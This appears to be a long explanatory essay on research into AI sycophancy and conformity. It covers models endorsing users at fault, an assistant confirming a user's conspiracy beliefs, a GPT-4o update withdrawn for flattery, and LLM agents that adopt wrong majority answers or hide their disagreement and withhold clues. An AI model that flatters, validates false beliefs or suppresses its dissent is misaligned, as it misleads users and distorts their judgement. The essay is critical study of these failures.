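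Researchers compared 11 models with people on three kinds of text. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was at fault. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

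The Decoder describes one of the forum cases, in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "No", praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

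Cheng and colleagues report that, across the three sets, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), because a relative increase can't be calculated from the forum's baseline of zero. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate.

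For the advice requests and the harmful statements, Cheng and colleagues also based these rates only on replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. The typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, or 29 per cent. When the models took a side, it was usually the user's, but more often they gave no explicit verdict. This may make little difference to the user, since the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

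The result on forum posts needs a similar qualification. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases, against zero for the community, but the researchers had chosen only posts where the community's verdict went against the poster. Individual members may well have disagreed with that verdict. As with Asch's critical trials, the sample had only one correct verdict, so it also cannot show whether the models distinguish people who were at fault from people who were not. Random verdicts would have sided with the poster about 50 per cent of the time. The finding does show that a person at fault had about an even chance of being told they were not.

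The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports tests run between March and August 2025 on models including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with downloadable weights. Developers have since replaced their main models more than once, so the rates describe an older generation of assistants. The effects of an agreeable reply on the reader should depend less on which model wrote it.

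### Conviction and willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues measured those effects in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four forum posts and read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether it was said to come from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

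Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who received agreement and people who received criticism.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
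| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

These are substantial differences for a single reply or a short chat. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those the assistant had criticised, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those it had agreed with.

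One possible reason is that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Someone who asks for advice has usually told only one side of the story, and an adviser can help by imagining the other. A reply that develops only the user's side may feel thoughtful while narrowing what the user thinks about.

The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, hidden instructions told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may therefore come from people who became less sure of themselves after talking to the critical version. The comparison cannot show whether the agreeable version made anyone surer than they were before the conversation.

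In the imagined conflicts, the forum had found the person at fault, so participants who felt in the right were disagreeing with many people who had considered the same facts. Nobody knew who was to blame in the participants' own conflicts, so a chatbot instructed to condemn them might have talked some blameless people into apologising. The live chats are strong evidence that both criticism and praise from a chatbot influence how people see their own behaviour. However, only the imagined conflicts give a reason to think that the agreeable version made participants' judgement worse.

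Participants trusted a reply less and thought it was of lower quality when they believed an AI had written it, but an agreeable reply influenced them about as much as when they believed a person had written it. A warm tone did not significantly change how they judged the conflict. Participants were more strongly influenced if they considered the adviser objective, and many described the agreeable chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Like the person in the probability example, they treated agreement as an impartial judgement.

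Flattery may also change how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed political topics, such as gun control, with chatbots. Some chatbots agreed with them and others disagreed. The first two experiments also included chatbots that had no special instructions or talked about cats and dogs instead, which provided the kind of comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. People who overrate their own ability may also be less inclined to check the next answer, though that would need a separate test.

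### Agreement in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often an assistant misleads people in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic at the time. The study covers more than sycophancy. It considers a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

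The researchers could not observe users' lives outside the conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations and rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. One model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest. When the researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

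Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or important personal actions were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

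These figures leave out most everyday sycophancy, because an assistant that flatters a user or fails to correct a small factual error would normally be rated mild. The severe category also includes made-up information as well as support for delusions, so the figures are not a rate of sycophancy. Still, when the researchers grouped moderate and severe cases by what had gone wrong, sycophantic validation was the most common way the assistant might distort beliefs, followed by false precision, such as giving exact odds for something nobody could know.

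The assistant most often risked giving a distorted picture of what another person thought or felt. Cheng and colleagues' experiments involved a similar situation, with only one party to a conflict in the conversation. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. The share was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Someone who accepts a wrong account of a friend's motives may never find out, whereas programmers often discover a bad answer when the program fails.

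In the most serious group of conversations, users described ordinary events, such as technical faults or activity on social media, as signs of a conspiracy against them. The assistant replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Some users asked for a second opinion ("am I crazy?") and then treated the assistant's agreement as proof. These conversations often ran to 30 or more exchanges, and the suspicions became more elaborate. An experiment with a single flattering reply is a weak model of these conversations, because users based each new question partly on the previous reply.

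Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs of harm from distorted beliefs, such as users having acted on a false belief. In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude had written for them and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following an assistant's advice do not always return to say so.

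Under this definition, relying on an assistant is not disempowering in itself. Someone can let it decide which screws to buy, or follow its medical advice for good reasons, without losing anything that matters to them. People who make their own decisions can still be disempowered if they are badly misled. A user may feel more confident and more in charge when Claude supports their false theory, so asking users whether they feel independent would not reveal the problem.

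### Changing the training and the rules

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because users complained of excessive flattery. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. The episode fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

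Withdrawing the update returned users to a model that was less flattering but still not impartial. Cheng and colleagues ran their main tests of GPT-4o on a version from November 2024, before the update, and that version already praised the visitor who left rubbish on a tree. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic of the 11 models endorsed users far more often than people did.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a user who is wrong. They prove that one such penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained assistant as little as possible. In the example with raters who prefer agreement by 55 to 45, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the advantage that agreement had gained. The assistant would still agree with 20 per cent of mistaken users, as it did before this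 training, because the method prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove what already existed.

The training system needs to recognise both when the assistant is agreeing and when the user is wrong, and the second is difficult. A penalty on all agreement would also make the assistant less willing to confirm correct answers, and a habit of contradicting users would be a form of anticonformity. Agreement can be implicit, as when a reply accepts the assumption behind a question, and the assistant might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system selected the highest-scoring of several replies, but they did not test their own version in training.

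Developers could also use raters who did not write the question. These raters should be less biased if people prefer agreement partly because they share the user's mistake. Developers could replace some human ratings with explicit rules or with ratings by other models, but a model trained on human preferences may have learned the same bias. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred replies with a greater potential for disempowerment, and did not reliably discourage them.

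Both companies have also written down what they want from their models. In its constitution for Claude, published in 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid sycophancy, to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The company accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills needs a different kind of help.

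OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Since October 2026, the company has organised it around five values, including human agency. Another, faithfulness to human intent, is the foundation for the rest. Models should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people value. These values can conflict when a user wants reassurance. A person who writes "tell me I was right to leave" has given a clear instruction but may also value an honest view of what happened, so the model has to judge which matters more.

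Such documents can guide training, but they do not show how an assistant behaves. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place before Anthropic published the new constitution, so they cannot show whether it has worked. About 60 per cent of them involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the models, the users who left feedback or people's trust in AI may have changed.

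A fair test of the newer rules would give the same questions to models from before and after a change, and include both users who are right and users who are wrong. A model that becomes better at correcting users who are wrong has improved only if it does not also start disputing users who are right. For advice on conflicts, which often have no single right answer, the test could check whether the model raises the other person's point of view and leaves the decision to the user.

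### Whether ratings work against the stated aims

There is good evidence that users' immediate approval can conflict with their better judgement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than the critical ones, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. Among Claude conversations with user feedback, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average.

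As the training example shows, even a small preference among raters can greatly change an assistant's behaviour if a developer trains hard enough on it. A developer who wants an assistant to encourage independent thinking may therefore undermine that aim by also training it on immediate approval.

Neither set of ratings proves that users prefer to be misled. Cheng and colleagues' participants each saw only one kind of reply, so they never chose between an agreeable adviser and a critical one, and the critical replies were often designed to be harsh. A tactful reply that raised the other person's point of view might have done better. The thumbs-up figures compare different conversations, and people may rate more generously when discussing a relationship than when debugging a program. Sharma and colleagues also note that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer.

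Commercial pressure can also discourage flattery. OpenAI withdrew its update after complaints, which shows that users object to flattery when they notice it. But they often don't notice it. OpenAI's trials had not revealed the problem, because the users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Users cannot rate a correction that the assistant never offered, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought that the agreeable chatbot was being fair. Competition may therefore remove gushing praise but leave subtler agreement in place. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and call for audits of models' behaviour before release.

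Developers could also change what they ask users, or when they ask it. If users rated advice about a quarrel a month later, when they knew how the other person had responded, their ratings would reflect more than the pleasure of being agreed with. An article on peacebuilding from the University of Notre Dame describes a measure for disputed questions by the researcher Jonathan Stray, called "maximum equal approval". It counts an answer as successful if people on opposing sides agree that it represents their views fairly. An assistant could not do well on this measure by telling each user that they were right. The measure suits arguments about values better than questions of fact, because people can feel fairly represented by an answer that gets the facts wrong.

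## Whether a dissenting AI frees people from a majority

An AI system that disagrees could provide the criticism that agreeable assistants leave out. It might help most when someone faces a unanimous group. In Asch's experiments, a single partner who answered correctly cut subjects' errors to a quarter of what they were against a unanimous majority. A dissenter can help by breaking the group's unanimity, so that a person who already doubts the majority no longer stands alone, or by supplying the right answer to a person who has not found it. Any disagreement breaks unanimity, even a wrong answer picked at random, but supplying the right answer requires the AI to be right where the majority is wrong.

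Researchers can separate these effects only on questions with at least three possible answers, because on a yes-or-no question anyone who dissents from a wrong majority is right.

### Robots and software agents as dissenters

*Adults still can't resist* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used Asch's line task, which has three possible answers, to test robots as dissenters. Vollmer and colleagues had found that an all-robot group had no measurable effect on adults. Qin and colleagues thought people were more likely to meet robots as a minority in a human group, and found that a single robot among humans did produce normative conformity.

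When the robot broke with the majority by choosing the correct line, participants conformed less and answered more accurately, though the effect was weaker than that of a human dissenter. When it chose a different wrong line from the majority, participants also conformed less but were no more accurate.

A wrong dissenter can therefore reduce conformity without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose 100 people face a unanimous wrong majority, and 65 choose the correct line, 30 the majority's line and 5 the remaining one. A robot then picks the remaining line. If 65 people still answer correctly but only 20 now follow the majority, the other 15 have chosen the robot's line. Ten people have moved from one wrong answer to another, but researchers who counted only agreement with the majority would count this as an improvement.

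Asch's own result was more favourable. Even a human dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority sharply reduced subjects' errors of all kinds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say whether using a robot caused the difference in results.

Software agents are easier to add to a group than robots. *Advocatus DiaBOTli* (Ballot, 2024), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested one in a preregistered online experiment with 94 people. The agent either agreed with a majority of confederates or dissented from it. People conformed less when the agent dissented, a medium-sized effect that did not depend on their attitudes to AI or on whether the task was social or analytical. But the agent's dissent improved accuracy more on social tasks than on analytical ones.

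Ballot concludes that an AI agent can probably break a majority's influence on any kind of task, but that its ability to persuade people of its own answer may depend on the task. This fits Qin and colleagues' results. The evidence is still tentative because it comes from a small student project. The difference between tasks is especially uncertain, since estimating it takes more participants than estimating the overall effect.

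### When the majority may be right

On Asch's critical trials the majority was always wrong, so subjects had nothing to lose by leaving it, but other majorities are often right. If five independent sources are each correct 70 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, their majority is right on about 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Suppose users would normally follow this majority, but an AI that always dissents leads them to reject a quarter of the majority's right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones. They would gain 4 correct answers and lose 21, so their score would fall from 84 to 67. They would benefit from the dissent only if they were more than five times as likely to reject a wrong majority answer as a right one.

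In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70 per cent of the test cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the model's predictions. The advisers disagreed because they had learned different rules from the data, not because anyone had told them to dissent.

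People were more accurate with a small panel of advisers than with one, but a larger panel did not improve their accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice.

A single dissenter in a panel of three should make users much less confident in the majority. If the advisers' errors were independent, a unanimous panel would be right about 93 per cent of the time. A panel split two to one would be right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. In this experiment, a unanimous panel was probably right less than 93 per cent of the time, because all the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases.

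The researchers did not assign the level of agreement, which varied from case to case. Cases on which the advisers agreed may also have looked clearer to the participants, which would make people readier to accept the advice however many advisers gave it.

### One opponent among three agents

The experiment with 127 people and three LLM agents, described earlier for its effects on factual questions, did control how far the agents agreed. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports it in full. Each participant discussed one factual question, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one question about values, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the discussion and after each of four rounds of messages.

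For 41 participants, all three agents took the opposing side throughout. For another 43, one agent opposed them and two supported them. The remaining 43 started with the same split, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

The lone opponent argued against people who already had two agents on their side, whereas the partner in Asch's experiment was an ally. This design therefore tests whether an outnumbered critic can persuade someone, which was Moscovici's question, and cannot show whether a dissenter frees people from a majority.

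In Lee and Lee's study, people with three opponents moved further from their first opinion on factual statements than people who saw opposition spread, by 0.68 standard deviations after the first round and 1.04 after the last. They also moved further than people with a lone opponent, by 0.67 standard deviations after the third round and 0.75 after the last. On value statements, the three groups moved about equally far.

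These effects are fairly large, but they count movement in either direction. The table uses the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model to separate total movement from net movement towards the opposing side. Both are in points on the opinion scale, averaged over the four rounds.

| | Three opponents | One opponent | Opposition that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statement: total movement | 31 | 24 | 18 |
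| Factual statement: net movement towards opponents | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Value statement: total movement | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Value statement: net movement towards opponents | 4 | −2 | −5 |

On factual statements, a lone opponent drew people about as far towards its side as three opponents did, even though two other agents defended the participant's view. The groups did not differ significantly in net movement. The three opponents caused more movement overall partly because they also drove more people the other way. Of the 31 points of movement in that group, about 22 were towards the agents and 10 were away from them, compared with 18 and 5 for the lone opponent. Some people who moved away may have been reacting against the group itself (anticonformity), while others may have found the agents' arguments weak.

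The results for spreading opposition are hard to interpret. Until the end of the second round, these participants had the same arrangement of agents as those with a lone opponent. Yet by then their confidence on factual statements had already risen 0.59 standard deviations more, a gap that narrowly missed significance. After the last round the gap was 0.77. Lee and Lee suggest that people became more confident because they saw agreement growing, but most of the gap was there before any agent changed sides, so chance differences between the groups may explain much of it.

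In the experiment's full results, the net rise in confidence did not differ significantly between the groups with three opponents and those with one. Lee and Lee claim in a shorter paper on the same experiment that a majority makes people more confident, but the differences they cite between these groups, of 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations, are in how much confidence changed in either direction.

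### How strong the evidence for conversion is

Lee and Lee argue that a lone opponent produced "conversion-like" change in some participants. Their main statistical support is that people with a lone opponent moved more consistently. On factual statements, 32.6 per cent of them (14 people) shifted towards the opponent in every round, compared with 24.4 per cent (10 people) of those with three opponents. This difference could easily be due to chance.

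Participants' written comments are more suggestive of independent judgement. Some said the dissenting agent made them check facts or reconsider their reasoning, and one was persuaded because it quoted "exact years and definitions". Others found vague or repeated disagreement stubborn. Checking a fact because somebody disputes it is a good example of independent judgement, but the comments cannot show how common it was.

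Other results from the same experiment are evidence against conversion. The three groups reported similar changes in their actual beliefs (p = 0.72) and said they had gone along with the agents against their true beliefs to a similar extent (p = 0.31). Conversion is often delayed, but participants last gave their opinions right after the fourth round. The experiment shows that an outnumbered AI critic can shift opinions on factual questions, but not that the shift lasts or came from deeper thought.

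People also seemed to like groups in which only one agent opposed them. They rated the agents in those groups roughly 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations higher than the three opponents on measures such as trust and usefulness. Lee and Lee credit the dissenter, but each rating was an average that included the two agents on the participant's side, so people may simply prefer agents that support them. However, the dissenter's own ratings were only slightly lower than the supporters', so criticism may be easier to accept when it comes with some support. A few participants dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men".

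The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone judged better, because Lee and Lee report how far people's opinions moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. The agents chose their sides according to the participant's first opinion, regardless of the facts. Someone who correctly said that koalas are not bears would have met an opponent arguing that they are.

### Whether AI agents keep up their dissent

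In Lee and Lee's experiment, the lone dissenter kept disagreeing because it was instructed to. In an ordinary panel, agents read one another's answers, and a dissenter may adopt the majority's answer before the user sees any disagreement.

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models with publicly available weights on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. In the baseline test, where seven participants all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to that answer 13.3 per cent of the time on average. One small model raised the average by switching on 40.8 per cent of questions, while none of the others exceeded 16.9 per cent. Each model tended to switch most on the tasks that models in general found hardest, which resembles informational influence in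 people.

A single ally made no significant difference on average. The models followed the wrong majority 14.1 per cent of the time when one of the seven participants gave the correct answer, compared with 13.3 per cent without an ally. Five of the 12 models, all small or medium-sized, conformed more with an ally than without one. The four largest conformed less, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. In the table, size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The percentages show how often models gave the majority's wrong answer on the eight tasks for which the researchers tried several allies.

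| Correct answers among the seven | Small models (up to 4 billion) | Medium models (7 to 14 billion) | Large models (27 billion and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until its supporters were close to losing their majority. This looks more like counting votes than the relief Asch's subjects felt when somebody else broke the unanimity. The larger models improved with every added ally, as one would expect if they used each correct answer as evidence.

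Soffer and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results on whether allies reduce conformity. In one, a few correct answers among the peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, while in another, a single correct ally increased conformity in most models on multiple-choice questions. In a third, a peer who gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity, as Qin and colleagues' robot did with people. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding one dissenting agent will keep the rest of a panel from conforming.

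A human who dissents among AI agents may fare no better. The models followed the wrong majority 17.4 per cent of the time when it was labelled "AI assistant", and 20.0 per cent of the time when one participant labelled as human gave the correct answer. A user who corrects a panel of agents might therefore fail to change its answer, though the human in these tests gave no reasons.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity to a unanimous majority, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. But Soffer and colleagues cite other work in which such reasoning made models less willing to accept a correct majority, so some of the apparent independence may be a general resistance to majorities. The models in these tests were also much smaller than today's leading systems. Results for larger models suggest that size helps when it makes a question easier, but even a strong model finds some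 questions hard. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes experiments in which agents that answered almost perfectly alone became highly susceptible once a group disagreed with them.

### Agents that give way but keep a trace of their first answer

An agent that changes its answer may have found a better one, or it may be repeating the group's. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside four models to try to distinguish these two cases. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer Madrid, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model had answered correctly alone, three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

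The researchers examined the models' internal activity as they began to give the wrong answer. Their tool translates this activity into a ranked list of words that the model is poised to produce. They defined retention as how often the original middle step was among the top 100 words, minus the rate for an unrelated place or university, so a retention of 0 means that the original step left no more trace than the unrelated one. They also repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it.

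| Model | Gave way, first answer visible | Gave way, first answer hidden | Retention, first answer visible | Retention, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Models that conformed were therefore often still working out the step that led to the correct answer. This resembles compliance, but it does not prove that the model privately believed its first answer. It could have worked out the step again from the question while repeating the majority's conclusion. When the researchers strengthened the trace of this step in the two Qwen models, the original answer returned in up to 41 and 19 per cent of cases, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated trace. This had no effect in the other two models.

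Three of the four models conformed more often when they could not see their own first answer, and the difference was very large in the smallest model. Deutsch and Gerard's students likewise conformed less after writing down their judgements. The similarity may be superficial, since models are not embarrassed to change their answers, and Llama showed the opposite pattern. A small change in what developers let an agent see may determine whether it keeps disagreeing.

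Ni and Zou had three copies of each of four models debate freely, and compared a vote based on the copies' stated answers with one based on their internal activity. After one round of discussion, the vote based on stated answers was at least as accurate for all four models, so reading internal activity is not yet a way to recover better answers.

### When withheld dissent makes discussion useless

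Hidden disagreement matters most when the group starts out wrong, because someone has to speak up before the others can reconsider. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, worked out how much withheld dissent a group of agents can tolerate. They start with a group in which all but a few agents have the wrong answer.

In each round, an agent in the correct minority states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability c. If it does, it comes to adopt that answer with probability a, so the minority shrinks at a rate of c × a. If it speaks up, its dissent may lead others to the right answer, although the majority's statements may also lead the agent itself to the wrong one. Mansuri and colleagues write the net gain from speaking up as γ, which is positive if agents that reconsider are right more than half the time. The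 correct minority grows if

(1 − c)γ > c × a, or equivalently c < γ/(γ + a).

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the correct minority grows as long as agents hide less than about 55 per cent of their disagreements. If agents more readily come to believe what they say, so that a is 0.9, the limit drops to 40 per cent. If they never came to believe it, the limit would be 100 per cent, because agents that kept the right answer in private could still speak up later.

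To compare this theory with real models, the researchers gave groups of agents tasks in which they had to pool private clues to find the answer. After each round, they also asked each agent separately for an answer that nobody else would see. They treated this as the agent's private answer, but acknowledged that it may not reflect a belief.

The nine models hid less disagreement when instructed to answer honestly and more when instructed to value cohesion. Discussion generally improved the group's accuracy less when agents hid more disagreement than the calculated limit. This effect was clear on three of the four sets of tasks and unclear on the other. Forcing some agents to hide every disagreement almost eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forcing agents to reveal every disagreement helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave much the same answers in public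 and in private, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

Models that reason before answering hid less disagreement but were quicker to adopt the majority's answer. They also tended to share clues that supported their own choice and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. These results seem to conflict with Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning halves conformity, but the models in that study had already solved each question alone, so reasoning could lead them back to the right answer. In Mansuri and colleagues' tasks, many agents lacked the clues to do that, and more reasoning may have helped them justify the answer they had been given.

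Groups also recovered from a wrong start more often than the theory predicted, and they did so when the hidden clues came out. The theory is based only on who agrees with whom, but a decisive piece of evidence can move a group to an answer that almost nobody supported before.

### What a panel needs if its disagreement is to inform a user

If agents discuss a question before they report to the user, their final agreement may hide how much they disagreed. Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees any other, and that the system combine those answers before discussion begins. The interface could then show the user the first and final answers. If three agents began with 200 euros for the bookkeeper's loan and one with 205, the interface should not present four final votes for 200 as four independent calculations.

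Disagreement is also informative only if it depends on the facts. When an honest, independent agent that is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with a bookkeeper who is 90 per cent sure, the bookkeeper's confidence should fall to about 79 per cent. An agent told to oppose the user would have disagreed either way, so its vote should not change the bookkeeper's confidence, although its arguments might, as a human devil's advocate's might. Users therefore need to know whether an agent reached its position itself or was assigned it. All three of Lee and Lee's agents ran on GPT-4o with assigned sides, so the number on each side carried no information about whether koalas are bears.

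More disagreement does not always help users. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study struggled when their advisers disagreed widely, and a larger panel gives users more explanations to read. A small panel of agents that make different mistakes would probably help more than a large one designed so that at least one agent always objects. Developers could test this by checking whether the dissent makes users more accurate overall, including in cases where the majority is right.

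The panel should also show its evidence, including any evidence against the answer an agent prefers. Lee and Lee suggest that agents should change their answers only when they find outside evidence, and should briefly record the reason for each change. The record would show the user whether an agent had found a mistake or merely joined the others. It would also make a lone dissenter more useful. If the one agent that answered 205 euros points to the clause on compounding, the bookkeeper can read the contract instead of deciding how much the other three votes are worth.

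## AI as devil's advocate in human groups

A person who finds the clause on compounding helps a group only by mentioning it. Suppose the bookkeeper is the most junior of four people in a meeting, and the other three have already agreed that the loan earns 200 euros. The bookkeeper needs their support for a promotion and may not mention the clause. Groups of equals lose information too, because people hold back doubts to avoid conflict or settle on an answer before everyone has spoken.

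A traditional remedy for conformity is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whatever they believe. An AI system could take this role in any online meeting and, unlike an employee, would not risk a promotion by disagreeing. But research on human devil's advocates gives reasons to doubt that this would help much.

### Why assigned dissent is weaker

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three others, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter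 had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same either way. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that the devil's advocate in their earlier study seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their initial view. Their new experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew disagreed privately with the assigned position, one who they knew agreed with it, and one whose view they did not know. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates. Since one advocate held the assigned view, insincerity cannot fully explain the difference. Knowing that the role was assigned apparently also weakened the effect.

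Nemeth gives one explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, but nobody can properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found a similar weakness among 201 employees and managers who made decisions in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start were less prone to look only for information that supported their favourite option. Appointing a devil's advocate was less effective at preventing this bias. The technique may still be useful alongside real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing choice when members had disagreed beforehand and one of them also played devil's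 advocate.

### Which kind of dissenter an AI is

One problem for human devil's advocates is the personal strain of the role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that constantly playing the antagonist is difficult for a team member, both practically and socially. An AI largely solves this problem, since no member has to risk their standing in the group.

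The other problem is that listeners discount an assigned argument, and using an AI does not obviously solve it. An AI instructed to oppose the group would object whatever the facts were, like the agents in Lee and Lee's experiment. It might do worse than a person, because listeners can wonder whether a human advocate believes the argument. An AI that objected only when its own answer differed from the group's would be closer to a sincere dissenter, but experiments on AI in human groups have mostly tested AIs assigned to object.

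Nemeth also describes a more demanding exercise that comes closer to real dissent. After one company decides to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then has to answer questions about it. An LLM could write such a memo in seconds. But according to Nemeth, much of the benefit comes from how the exercise affects the writer's own thinking, and a team that leaves the writing to an AI would lose that benefit.

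### An advocate that opposed an algorithm or the majority

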